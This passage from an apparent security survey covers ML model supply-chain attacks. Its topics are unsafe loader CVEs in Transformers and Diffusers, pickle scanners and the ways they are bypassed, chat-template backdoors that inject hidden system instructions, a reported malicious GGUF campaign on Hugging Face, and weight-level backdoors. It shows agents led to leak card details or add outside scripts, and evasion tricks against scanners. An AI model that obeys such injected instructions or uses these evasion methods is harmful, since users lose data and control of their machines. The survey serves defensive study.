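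Custom operators are even harder to verify. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 300* describes a warning that the company's scanner gives when a SavedModel contains an operator that is not part of standard TensorFlow. The graph contains only the operator's name and connections, and the code is usually in a compiled library, so a graph checker can't determine what the operator does. Refusing unknown operators is the sensible default, and a user who needs one should treat the library like any other software from that publisher.

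TensorFlow recommends a sandbox because there are "no good ways to detect malicious models/graphs/checkpoints". Monitoring a model as it runs may work better than inspecting it beforehand. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes RE-MOAT, a monitoring tool that detected all four of Zhu and colleagues' attacks. But four published attacks are a small test, and RE-MOAT detected them during inference, when the malicious graph was already running.

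### Structural checks in ONNX and mobile formats

ONNX is safer to begin with because its set of operators is limited. The ONNX project's checker tests whether a file is a well-formed graph. Each standard operator must exist in the declared version and have permitted settings, and each operation may use only values that are already available. An optional stricter mode also infers types and shapes and reports contradictions. By default, the checker does not examine custom operators, and it never tests whether the graph computes what its publisher claims.

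Large ONNX models keep their tensors in separate files, and the graph contains the path to each one. The publisher chooses these paths, so the loader has to resolve any symbolic links and confirm that each path leads to an ordinary file inside the model's directory. Otherwise a model could make the program read another file on the machine as weights. A checksum of the graph file alone doesn't cover the tensors.

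TensorFlow Lite and ExecuTorch, PyTorch's runtime for phones and other small devices, both store models in a format called FlatBuffers. The runtime reads a value by following offsets within the file, so a false offset could lead it outside the file. A structural check confirms beforehand that the offsets stay inside, roughly as the header checks do for safetensors, but it doesn't verify the operations in the model. Both runtimes can also load a model without this check, so developers have to make sure that their program performs it.

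### Proving that one user's data stays separate

A graph of ordinary operators can still contain an attack. Servers usually process requests from several users in a batch, and each user's answer should depend only on that user's input. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, added a few operators to the ONNX graph of Gemma-2b-IT, a small language model from Google. When the attacker's request contains a trigger phrase, these operators copy values between positions in the batch. The attacker can then receive another user's answer or replace it. These two attacks always work once triggered. A third attack shifts the model's internal values to make it repeat the other user's prompt, and often succeeds, but not always.

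The attack doesn't require file access, a network connection or a malformed graph, so an operator allowlist would probably not stop it. The researchers instead built a verifier for the one property the attack breaks. It analyses how information flows through the graph and tries to prove that no user's input can affect another user's output.

The general method is to label each input with its position in the batch and follow the labels through every operation. Adding a constant to each user's values keeps the labels separate, while averaging over the whole batch mixes them. The property holds if every output carries only the label of its own position. Sound checks usually reject some safe programs. A check that only follows labels, for example, would reject a graph that copies data between positions under a condition that can never be true.

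Küchler and colleagues ran their verifier on models from Hugging Face and found more than 200 that accidentally mix users' data. The cause was dynamic quantization, which rounds numbers to fewer bits using a scale computed from the current data. If the scale comes from the whole batch, one user's input slightly changes how the model rounds another's. This is a much weaker failure of isolation than the backdoor, and it doesn't mean anyone could read another user's prompt.

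The proof assumes that the server sorts requests and answers correctly, and that the compiler translates the graph faithfully. The second assumption is a considerable one for ONNX. *ShadowLogic* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 500 models in which about 9.2 percent of optimizations crashed or produced an invalid model, and nearly 30 percent of the classification networks changed in accuracy. Someone who verifies an ONNX graph should therefore run the verifier again after optimization, on the graph the server will execute.

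## Checking configuration, chat templates and repository code

Loading a repository with flawless safetensors weights can still run an attacker's code, either from the repository's own Python files or from another repository that the configuration references. The chat template can also do harm just by changing the model's input.

### What trust_remote_code covers

The `trust_remote_code` setting allows a repository's own Python code to run. It is off by default in Transformers and in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. If a repository needs its own code and the setting is off, Diffusers stops with an error that links to the Python file, so the user can read it before deciding whether to turn the setting on. But the setting allows whatever code the repository contains when it is loaded, which may differ from what the user read.

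The setting also has no effect on code that users start themselves. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release, copying its description almost word for word. The repository included a script, `loader.py`, that downloaded password-stealing malware for Windows. It had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it in May 2026. It is unknown how many people ran the script, and automated downloads can inflate the count.

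### A configuration field that fetched code

In Transformers, one line of `config.json` could make the library download and run a stranger's Python with `trust_remote_code` off (CVE-2026-4372). Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, written by the flaw's finders, traces it to three design decisions:

1. The library copied every field of `config.json` that it did not recognize onto its own configuration object, including fields meant only for internal use.
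2. One internal field, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selected the code that computes attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others.
3. If the field's value looked like the name of a Hub repository, the library downloaded that repository as a package of attention code and imported it. It did not consult `trust_remote_code`.

The developers had anticipated part of the danger. When the library read a configuration, it replaced the public version of this field with the caller's own choice, and when it saved one, it deleted the internal version. But it did not delete the internal version when reading a file, so an attacker could still set it there.

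Version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, fixed the flaw in two ways. The library now ignores two internal fields by name, and it requires `trust_remote_code=True` for attention packages from outside Hugging Face's `kernels-community` organization. The second change is stronger because it still works if an attacker finds another way to set the package's name. The first is a denylist, and Pluto Security would prefer an allowlist of permitted fields.

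Sources disagree about which versions were vulnerable. MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), the official CVE record, lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security lists only 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only when the optional `kernels` package is installed. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security identifies the change that introduced the vulnerable code path, while the official record does not specify the first affected version.

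Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions over six months. But people downloaded the `kernels` package only about 1.7 million times in that period, and that figure is a much better guide to how many installations an attacker could have reached. An assessment attached to the MITRE record in late May recorded no exploitation.

Users had little reason to upgrade quickly, because the release notes for 5.3.0 mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a list of routine fixes and the CVE record did not appear until 81 days later. At that point, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 percent of weekly installations.

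### A check in one request and a load in the next

A program has a gap between check and use when it approves one thing and then acts on another. Sometimes an attacker changes the file between the two steps. The gap can also exist when nothing changes, because the code that checks and the code that acts read from different places.

Before version 0.38.0, Diffusers had both problems. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reports that the library first fetched a configuration file and refused to continue if it found signs of custom code while `trust_remote_code` was off. It then fetched the rest of the repository in a second request. A different function read the configuration again to determine which Python file to import, then ran that file without repeating the check.

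Three CVE numbers cover the resulting flaws. The table combines Zaban and Shani's account with the official descriptions in MITRE's *CVE-2026-44827* (2026), MITRE's *Diffusers* (2026) and OSV's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026).

| Flaw | What the check examined | What the loader used |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | An empty setting, which it took to mean no custom code | The same empty setting turned into the text "None", which matched a file called `None.py` |
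| CVE-2026-45804 | The configuration at the time of the first request | The repository at the time of the second request |
| CVE-2026-44513, code from a second repository | The file list of the model's own repository | The Python file in the second repository |
| CVE-2026-44513, model loaded from a local folder | Nothing, because the check was part of the download function | Custom code from the folder or from the Hub |

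Zaban and Shani describe all of these as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws. MITRE classifies CVE-2026-45804 the same way, but OSV classifies CVE-2026-44513 as code injection. The difference matters to users because pinning a repository to one revision prevents the publisher from swapping files between requests but doesn't protect against a malicious file that was already there.

The swap had to happen within about 0.3 seconds, and it worked only on users who did not already have the files. An attacker could not time it precisely enough to target one person. But a repository with 100,000 fresh downloads a day receives about 1.16 per second, so each swap would affect an average of 0.35 users. With 1,000 downloads a day, the attacker would need nearly 300 swaps to affect one user. The attack was therefore realistic mainly for publishers of very popular repositories, who have the most to lose,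 or for someone who had taken over such a publisher's account.

Hugging Face fixed all the variants by moving the check into the function that every load of custom code goes through, whether the code comes from the Hub or a local folder.

Zaban and Shani found a related flaw in Transformers that affects people who turn on `trust_remote_code`. Some of the library's loading functions record which version of the repository supplied the configuration but do not specify that version when they fetch the code, so a publisher can add malicious code between the two steps. The library prints a warning about the new file but still runs it. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw, but Zaban and Shani do not mention a fix.

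### Configurations that name what to build

Some configuration systems are designed to create objects from names. Hydra, an open-source Python library, reads settings from YAML, a text format similar to JSON. A field called `_target_` gives the full name of a class or function, and Hydra's `instantiate` function imports and calls it with the neighbouring fields as arguments. NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for speech and language models, uses such configurations and stores them in its model files.

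This lets researchers conveniently swap components without editing code. It also gives whoever writes the file the same power that the early `.keras` format did. A safe YAML parser doesn't remove that power, because the file contains only ordinary text.

A program that loads Hydra configurations from strangers should check each target against an allowlist immediately before calling it. The list should contain the full names of permitted classes and functions, not whole modules. The program should also limit the arguments, since a permitted class may accept a file path or a web address. One target can supply an argument to another, so the program has to check every level of a nested configuration.

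### Chat templates and the host machine

A chat template can be used to attack the computer that renders it, as the LiteLLM flaw showed. In Python, an expression that can read any attribute of an object can reach the object's class, and through it much of the interpreter. llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, rendered the templates in GGUF files without restricting which attributes they could read, so a malicious model could run code on the host (CVE-2024-34359). The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.2.72, in May 2024.

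The remedy is to render chat templates in a restricted environment. Jinja has a sandboxed mode that blocks access to Python's internal attributes, and Palo Alto Networks treats a GGUF template rendered outside such an environment as a security risk. llama.cpp and other C++ programs use template engines that don't run on Python, so the usual attacks, which rely on Python's internals, don't work there.

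A restricted template can still take too long to render. Nesting three loops of 10,000 iterations each produces a trillion steps, so a server that accepts uploaded models also needs a time limit on rendering.

### Instructions the user never sees

Restricted rendering protects the host but leaves the template's output alone, and that output is the text the model obeys. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested what an attacker can do with nothing more. They left the weights unchanged and added fewer than ten lines to the template of a GGUF model. If T is the original template, *m* the conversation, *t* a trigger phrase and *p* a hidden instruction, the altered template T′ works like this:

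T′(*m*) = *p* followed by T(*m*), if the latest user message contains *t*

T′(*m*) = T(*m*), otherwise

The hidden instruction goes into the system message, which models are trained to treat as authoritative. Without the trigger, the altered template produces the same text as the original, so ordinary use does not reveal the change. The triggers were phrases that users would plausibly type, such as a request to answer precisely.

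The researchers tested 18 open-weight models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the original and the altered template, both with and without the trigger phrase, to separate the effect of the template from that of the phrase. They then tested three models in 3,868 runs on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, two sets of tasks that measure whether attackers can redirect an AI agent.

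| What the researchers measured | Original template, no trigger | Altered template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Attacker's web address shown in the answer | 0% | 90% |
| Address hidden in an HTML comment | 0% | 81% |
| Address in encoded form | 0% | 67% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded, Mistral-8B | at most 0.8% | 60.9% |
| The same, GPT-OSS-20B | at most 0.8% | 68.9% |
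| The same, Qwen3-8B | at most 0.8% | 19.2% |

The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. A model with the altered template answered medicine instead of the priesthood when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him. Results for three of the models barely changed across four programs used to run them, which is expected because each program renders the template before passing any text to the model.

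The baseline for factual questions is surprisingly high, given that the questions come from a reading-comprehension test, the prompt as described doesn't include the passage, and some of the models are very small. Exact-match scoring also seems ill-suited to answers in full sentences. The absolute percentages may therefore be unreliable, but a fall from 90 to 15 percent is too large for a scoring problem to explain.

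Fogel and colleagues also slightly overstate their results when they claim that the attack bypassed every defence they tested. On Agent Security Bench, one defence cut the success rate against Mistral-8B from 83 to 36 percent, but it also made the agent fail all its legitimate tasks, which makes it impractical. The other defences had almost no effect. They look for malicious instructions in web pages, emails and tool descriptions, whereas the template puts its instruction where the operator's would be.

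Qwen3-8B resisted the attacks better than the other two models. In most of the failed attacks, it either focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while still reasoning, so the researchers don't attribute its resistance to caution.

Two small demonstrations used unmodified agent software. In the first, a browsing agent bought goods from a mock shop. In all four runs that reached the checkout, it sent the card details to the researchers' server and completed the purchase as normal. In the second, a coding agent added a link to an outside script to the web application it was building and did not mention the link in its summary. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that also hides the instruction in the system prompt, but targets models that classify text.

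### The November 2026 campaign

Attackers have since used chat templates on the public Hub. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, the models had 2,428 downloads in total.

The account Mir2k published two models advertised as uncensored. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* (2026), a summary of Japanese press coverage, dates the uploads to 14 and 16 November. Both files had a Windows program appended after the last tensor. GGUF loaders read only the parts of the file that the header points to, so the models worked normally and the program did nothing. The safetensors loader would have rejected a file with data appended this way.

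On 26 November, Mir2k changed both chat templates. The new version contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. The hidden program was extracted from the model file and started only if the user copied and ran that line.

The program, which Düzgün calls ollie, gives an attacker remote control of the computer. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, it steals passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, records keystrokes, and takes screenshots and webcam pictures. It also mines the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer is idle. To hide the program in one model file, Mir2k added about half a megabyte of filler after it, enough to defeat a scanner that reads only the end of the file. The other model file held a compressed copy with no recognizable signature.

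The second account, timdedid, published three models aimed at coding agents. Their files contained no program, but when a user's message included a trigger phrase, the chat template inserted a fake system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had tested this method. Düzgün could not retrieve the script, so what it did is unknown.

The number of people harmed is probably far below 2,428. One person can download a model several times, as Düzgün acknowledges, although the title refers to "victims". The count was also made just one day after Mir2k changed its templates, so many people will have downloaded versions of its models that never displayed the command. However, the scan could find only what its author had programmed it to detect, so there may be more than five such models.

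Düzgün's account has little outside confirmation. The press reports retell it without independently analysing the files, and they sometimes contradict it. HeadTopics implies that the malware ran as soon as an application loaded the new template, though the user had to run the command. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), from the Hong Kong outlet HK01, describes the Mir2k files as clean at first, although the program was in them from the start. The same article reports that Hugging Face had removed all five repositories by 29 November, by which time they had 2,807 downloads. The removal supports Düzgün's finding but doesn't confirm the details. Düzgün, who also develops the scanner GGUF Radar, published identifying data that other researchers could use to check the files.

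### Checking a repository before loading it

All these attacks exploit either a file that nobody checked or a difference between what someone checked and what ran. The procedure below addresses both for a model in the Transformers library.

**Pinning an exact revision** by its full commit hash would have kept Mir2k's later template from reaching anyone who had already chosen a revision. If the configuration refers to other repositories, the user should pin a revision for each of them or refuse the model.

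**It is best to download the files once, and only the types needed.** In the first line below, `COMMIT` stands for the full commit hash. The list of patterns leaves out Python files and pickles.

```
path = snapshot_download("publisher/model", revision="COMMIT",
         allow_patterns=["*.json", "*.jinja", "*.safetensors"])

# check the files in path, then load them with the network off
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(path, local_files_only=True)
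```

The model directory should be read-only from the start of the checks until loading finishes, so that no other program can change a file after it has been checked. Checking and loading should also be done offline. Setting the environment variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` before Python starts configures Hugging Face's libraries not to contact the Hub. This would have stopped the Transformers attack, whose code was in a second repository, unless that repository was already on the disk. Local code can still be unsafe offline, as the Diffusers flaw with local folders showed. If the model needs a Python file, someone has to read it before it runs.

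**The checker should accept only known configuration fields.** It should have a list of fields for each architecture, with a type and a range for each field, and reject anything that doesn't match. The ranges limit how much memory a file can make the library reserve. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers per token takes 262 MB at two bytes per number, and adding three zeros to the vocabulary size raises that to 262 GB. The checker can also compare these values with the tensor shapes in the safetensors header. The list takes work to maintain because new versions of a model family often add fields.

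**The checker should compare the chat template with the original publisher's.** Many GGUF files come from volunteers who convert a company's model to a smaller format, so an official template usually exists. The checker should extract the template from the downloaded file, because Pillar Security has shown that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one. Some models have several templates, such as a separate one for tool use, and the checker should compare each one.

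Fogel and colleagues doubt that this would work at scale, because many organizations change templates for good reasons and every change would raise an alarm. But they found only 3,130 distinct templates in over 1.8 million GGUF files, and a platform could have people review that many. An individual user can avoid the problem by giving the program the official template to use instead of the one in the file, which llama.cpp and Transformers both allow.

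If no official template exists, the user can **render test conversations** without running the model and look for text that came from neither the messages nor the expected markers. Any conversation would reveal Mir2k's template, because it added its instruction every time, but the timdedid template would pass unless a test message happened to contain the trigger.

The tester can write better tests by reading the template's text. A simple trigger has to appear there as a quoted phrase, so the tester can collect every quoted phrase and put each one into a user message. The tester should also confirm that the tests reach both outcomes of every condition in the template. An attacker can still hide the trigger by encoding it or assembling it from pieces. Formatting messages rarely requires either, so a user who finds such code should reject the template.

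## Scanning for malicious models

A scanner looks for signs of known attacks in a file and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Hugging Face scans every upload this way. Scanning is a weaker check than verification, which tries to prove that a file has a stated property. It takes little compute and needs no changes to the loader, but it can miss malicious files and flag harmless ones.

### How a scanner reaches a label

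JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three steps in PickleScan, the open-source tool that Hugging Face uses to scan pickle files. PickleScan first identifies the file's type, because PyTorch often wraps a pickle in a ZIP archive. It then reads the pickle's instructions without executing them and collects the names of the functions and classes they import. Finally, it compares those names with a denylist.

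Scanners differ mainly in how they treat a name that isn't on their lists. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners. ModelScan uses a denylist, so an unlisted name passes. Fickling uses a short allowlist of basic Python types and reports everything else. PickleScan uses both kinds of list and gives a name on neither a label between safe and dangerous. In the tests, Fickling flagged 99.6 percent of the benign files it could scan, and PickleScan flagged 25.4 percent (177 of 697). ModelScan flagged 4.2 percent but failed to scan about 30 percent of the files.

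A function's name alone is weak evidence of an attack because harmless models also use dangerous functions. Python's `getattr` reads an attribute of an object, and an attacker can use it to reach other functions, but many image models in the YOLO family need it to load. Qin and colleagues collected 8,859 pickle files that had Hugging Face scan results and came from popular repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files "unsafe", but the researchers read the instructions in all 21 and found no attacks.

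### Where each step fails

A scanner can miss malicious instructions when it interprets a file differently from the loader. PickleScan used to identify files by their extension. If a plain pickle had an extension that PyTorch uses, PickleScan tried to read it as a PyTorch archive, hit an error and never examined the instructions. PyTorch identifies files by their contents, so it loaded the pickle (CVE-2025-10155). PickleScan also stopped with an error when a ZIP archive stored a wrong checksum for its contents, but PyTorch's standard build skips that check and loaded the archive (CVE-2025-10156).

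*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes 22 ways Python libraries load pickle-based models. Existing scanners missed malicious files entirely in 19 of them.

A scanner can also open the right file and misread it. PickleScan searches back through earlier instructions to work out which function an instruction imports, but its loop used to stop before checking the first instruction. According to OSV, the same error affected ModelScan and the scanner on Hugging Face's website. PickleScan's developers fixed it in version 0.0.27 by adding 1 to the end of the loop's range.

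The denylist itself can have gaps. OSV's *Picklescan Bypasses Unsafe Globals Check using pty.spawn* (2025) describes a standard Python library that can start other programs and was not on the list. In the third flaw that JFrog found, the list did contain the dangerous package, but PickleScan matched only exact module names, so a file that imported from a module inside the package was labeled "suspicious" instead of "dangerous" (CVE-2025-10157). The user still saw a warning, but users will soon stop reading a warning that appears on a third of all files, as Hugging Face's middle label, "caution", did in Qin and colleagues' sample (2,998 of 8,859 files).

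JFrog reported its three flaws on 29 June 2025, and PickleScan's maintainer fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September.

An attacker may also call a listed function without naming it in the usual place. Some functions take another function's name as text and look it up, so the dangerous name appears only among the arguments. An OSV advisory about PickleScan versions before 1.0.4 suggests searching the arguments for such text, treating unknown functions as dangerous, or switching to an allowlist. Pickle can also refer to a function by its number in a table, and Qin and colleagues showed that a file can alter the table first. ModelScan completed its scans of both their test files and reported nothing.

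JFrog still prefers a well-maintained denylist because it argues that a strict allowlist slows people down until they turn it off. JFrog has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells a scanner built around its own research team's list, but Fickling's 99.6 percent shows that the objection has merit. An allowlist works better in a loader such as PyTorch's weights-only mode, where refusing a harmless file only blocks access to that file. A scanner that flags nearly everything doesn't help its users tell harmless files from malicious ones.

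### Four scanners on the Hugging Face Hub

Digregorio and colleagues tested whether the Hub's scanners would catch exploits for the six Keras and Skops flaws they had found. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded the six exploit files several weeks after the flaws became public, without disguising them. They added six Keras models for comparison, some of which contained a Lambda layer, which can hold Python code. One of the comparison models turned out to be identical to the exploit for the HDF5 flaw, so there were eleven distinct files.

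Two of the four scanners, ClamAV and PickleScan, detected no threat in any file. This is unsurprising for ClamAV, a general antivirus program not designed for model files. PickleScan labelled every file "not a pickle", including one that was a pickle with the extension `.skops`. When the researchers uploaded the same bytes as `.pkl` or `.pt`, PickleScan recognized the attack. The table gives the results of the other two scanners, commercial products from Protect AI and JFrog, and the Hub's final label.

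| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, ordinary function named as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, helper function that turns off safe mode | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras HDF5, malicious Lambda layer | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, attribute flaw | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops, `operator` flaw | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
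| Pickle with a `.skops` extension | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras`, malicious Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras`, harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| HDF5, harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras` and HDF5 models with no Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Of the seven malicious files, four were labelled "Unsafe", two "Safe", and one had no label. JFrog marked every Lambda layer for which it returned a result as unsafe, whether or not the layer did anything, so it seems to have detected the layer rather than the attack. Protect AI did worse with these layers, calling the harmless ones suspicious and passing the malicious one in the `.keras` file. Its warning about the second Keras exploit came from the same general rule about Lambda layers.

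The Hub displayed "Safe" for the two Skops files, although both run an attacker's code. Neither commercial scanner supported the format, and the Hub shows the most severe label that any scanner returns. No scanner returned a severe one. A label such as "not scanned" would have been accurate. The wording matters because 39 of the 53 practitioners in the researchers' survey said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners.

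The test shows that public, undisguised exploits could get a reassuring label weeks after disclosure. Eleven files are too few to establish an error rate, and the vendors may have added rules since the test.

### SafePickle counts instructions

Someone has to maintain a denylist by hand. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, train a classifier instead. Their scanner ignores the names of functions and looks only at how often each kind of pickle instruction occurs. If a file has *n* instructions and instruction *i* occurs *c* times, the classifier receives the value

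f(*i*) = *c* / *n*

for each *i*. The values add up to 1, so they do not depend directly on the file's size.

The researchers collected 648 benign and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face and labelled them by translating each pickle into readable Python. Their best classifier, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, detected 87.5 percent of the malicious test files and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the benign ones. Those percentages are consistent with a test set of 16 malicious and 130 benign files, with 14 malicious files detected and four benign files flagged. If so, missing one more malicious file would have lowered the detection rate by about six points.

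The paper's main comparison is misleading. The paper reports an F1 score of 90.01 percent for SafePickle and at most 62.75 percent for existing scanners. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. SafePickle's figure matches the average of its F1 scores for malicious files and for benign files, where a high score is easier to get. But PickleScan's figure, at least, matches its score for malicious files alone. By that measure SafePickle scores about 82 percent, which is still well ahead.

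The choice of files may also have favoured SafePickle. PickleScan flagged all 648 benign files in this collection, but a quarter of the benign files in Qin and colleagues' test. Ohayon and colleagues may have gathered files that existing scanners flagged, which would make those scanners look worse than they are in ordinary use.

A better test of the classifier is to run it on files from another source. The researchers trained it on their own collection and ran it on the files Kellas and colleagues used to evaluate PickleBall, the loader that derives an allowlist from a library's source code.

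| Method, on the PickleBall files | Malicious files stopped | Benign files flagged or refused | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePickle | 93.0% | 39.2% | 81.22% |
| PickleBall | 100% | 20.2% | 76.09% |
| PickleScan | 97.2% | 7.5% | 86.79% |

SafePickle let more attacks through than PickleBall and rejected about twice as many benign files, yet its reported F1 is higher. With 82 malicious and 255 benign files, the rates in the table give it an F1 of about 59 percent. PickleScan did better than SafePickle on every measure, including the paper's own. SafePickle's advantages are that it needs no policy for each library and checks a file in under a millisecond. However, the 14 seconds that the paper lists for PickleBall appears to be the time to generate a policy, not to check a file.

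Ohayon and colleagues also report that SafePickle caught all nine evasive files that they rebuilt themselves, based on the work of Liu and colleagues. Most of these files differ in how they package a pickle, for instance inside a ZIP or another compressed archive. The result therefore shows that SafePickle unpacks files properly, but it is little evidence of how well the tool detects attacks whose instructions look different from those in the training data. SafePickle also caught five real malicious files, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

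The classifier will probably have trouble with new attacks because it uses instruction frequencies but not function names. If an ordinary model's pickle has 10,000 instructions and an attacker adds four that call a harmful function, no frequency changes by more than about 0.04 percentage points. A harmless call that uses the same four instructions produces the same values. The researchers leave resistance to deliberately altered frequencies for future work.

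### Looking at context and behaviour

DITTO, Qin and colleagues' own scanner, checks function names and the context in which they appear. It finds the pickle with the framework's real loader, so both identify the file type the same way, then simulates the instructions without making any sensitive call. A language model classifies whether the steps leading to each unfamiliar function are part of normal loading. In one malicious model, DITTO reduced 258 recorded steps to the two that mattered. On 959 benign and 92 malicious files, it missed no attacks and raised false alarms on 0.7 percent of the benign files. But the steps can include text written by the attacker, who might try to use it to mislead the language model into classifying the file as harmless.

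*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that runs a model and records its requests to the operating system, such as to open files or connect to the network. It also traces each request back to the loading or use of the model. ModelShield raised no false alarms on the PickleBall files but missed malicious ones that did nothing harmful while being monitored. It takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model.

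In a scan of 105,000 Hugging Face models uploaded in spring 2026, ModelShield found 41 malicious ones. ModelScan detected 29 percent of these, PickleScan 56 percent, Fickling 80 percent and another scanner, ModelAudit, 93 percent. The comparison favours ModelShield, since it includes only attacks that ModelShield caught.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious files are rare. Suppose that 1 file in 10,000 is malicious, and that a scanner detects 99 percent of malicious files and wrongly flags 1 percent of benign ones. A million files then include 100 malicious ones, of which the scanner flags 99. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

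99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98 percent

The same calculation with published error rates gives similar results.

| Scanner and test data | Real alarms per million files | False alarms per million files | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| DITTO, its own benchmark | 100 | about 7,000 | 1.4% |
| SafePickle, its own data | about 88 | about 30,800 | 0.3% |
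| PickleScan, PickleBall files | about 97 | about 74,500 | 0.1% |

A reasonable assumption is that one in 10,000 models on a public hub is malicious. Ali and Case's scan found about 1 in 2,600, and they cite an earlier project, MalHug, that found 91 in 705,000, or about 1 in 7,700. Düzgün found only five in nearly 3.3 million repositories but was looking for tricks in GGUF files. These counts exclude any malicious models the scans missed.

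Protect AI's totals are consistent with this. Digregorio and colleagues quote figures showing that by April 2025 it had scanned 1.41 million repositories and flagged unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. At Ali and Case's rate, that many repositories would contain about 540 malicious models, roughly 1 percent of the number flagged. The two counts come from different periods and use different definitions, so this is only a rough check.

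For half the alarms in the example to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 1 benign file in 10,000. Current benchmarks are too small to show that a scanner meets this limit. A scanner that raised no alarms on 959 benign files could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.3 percent, or 30 in 10,000.

The share of correct alarms also depends on where the files come from. If 1 file in 100 is malicious, as might be true of files attached to unsolicited emails, half of the same scanner's alarms are correct.

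### Acting on a scan result

A scanner alarm is a reason to set the file aside and inspect it. The reviewer needs to see which function the file calls and with what arguments, and `pickletools` can list these without loading the file. Finding a safetensors copy of the model is often quicker. A company that needs few models can reasonably delete every flagged file, but a public hub that did so would remove thousands of harmless ones.

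Scanning is useful for filtering out copies of known attacks. In the example, 989,902 files pass and only one of them is malicious, but this only holds for attacks like the ones in the scanner's tests. Anyone can download PickleScan and keep changing a malicious file until it passes. A clean result is therefore no reason to turn off PyTorch's weights-only mode or load a pickle outside a sandbox.

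Users should treat a model as unscanned if the scan fails or doesn't support the file's format. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested ModelScan on 135 groups of synthetic files with known labels. All 67 of its verdicts were correct, but it gave none for the other 68 groups, 48 of which were malicious. A program that counted "no verdict" as "clean" would have let all 48 through. JFrog advises organizations to block a model if its scan fails for any reason, which is sound advice with any scanner.

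A scan result also covers only the bytes the scanner read. In the fake OpenAI repository of May 2026, the harmful code was in a script next to the model. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the script fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change what it did without touching the repository. The malware it installed also checked for virtual machines and sandboxes, so a scanner that runs the files might miss its behaviour.

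## What a clean load does not show

Even scanning every byte of a safetensors file reveals almost nothing about how the model will behave. An attacker can train a model to misbehave and save its weights as ordinary numbers in tensors with the right names, types and shapes.

### How weights hold a backdoor

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase, and then does something the attacker chose. A single neuron can act as the switch. It multiplies its inputs *x* by weights *w*, adds up the results, subtracts a threshold *b*, and outputs zero unless the total is positive:

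output = max(0, *w* · *x* − *b*)

If a neuron's weights match one unusual pattern and its threshold is just below that pattern's score, the neuron outputs zero on ordinary text. When the pattern appears, the neuron's output can push the rest of the model toward the attacker's answer.

A parser can't detect the backdoor because it checks lengths, types and offsets, and these are all valid in the altered file. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger by chance, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 different 20-token prompts.

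Microsoft researchers built a backdoor of this kind, called Lazarus, by repurposing fewer than ten rarely active neurons without retraining the model, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). In one example, a change of date during a routine task could make an agent download and run the attacker's code. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

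### Two demonstrations from 2026

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026, describes a backdoored version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. An abliterated model has been altered to stop refusing requests, and people often download modified weights for this reason.

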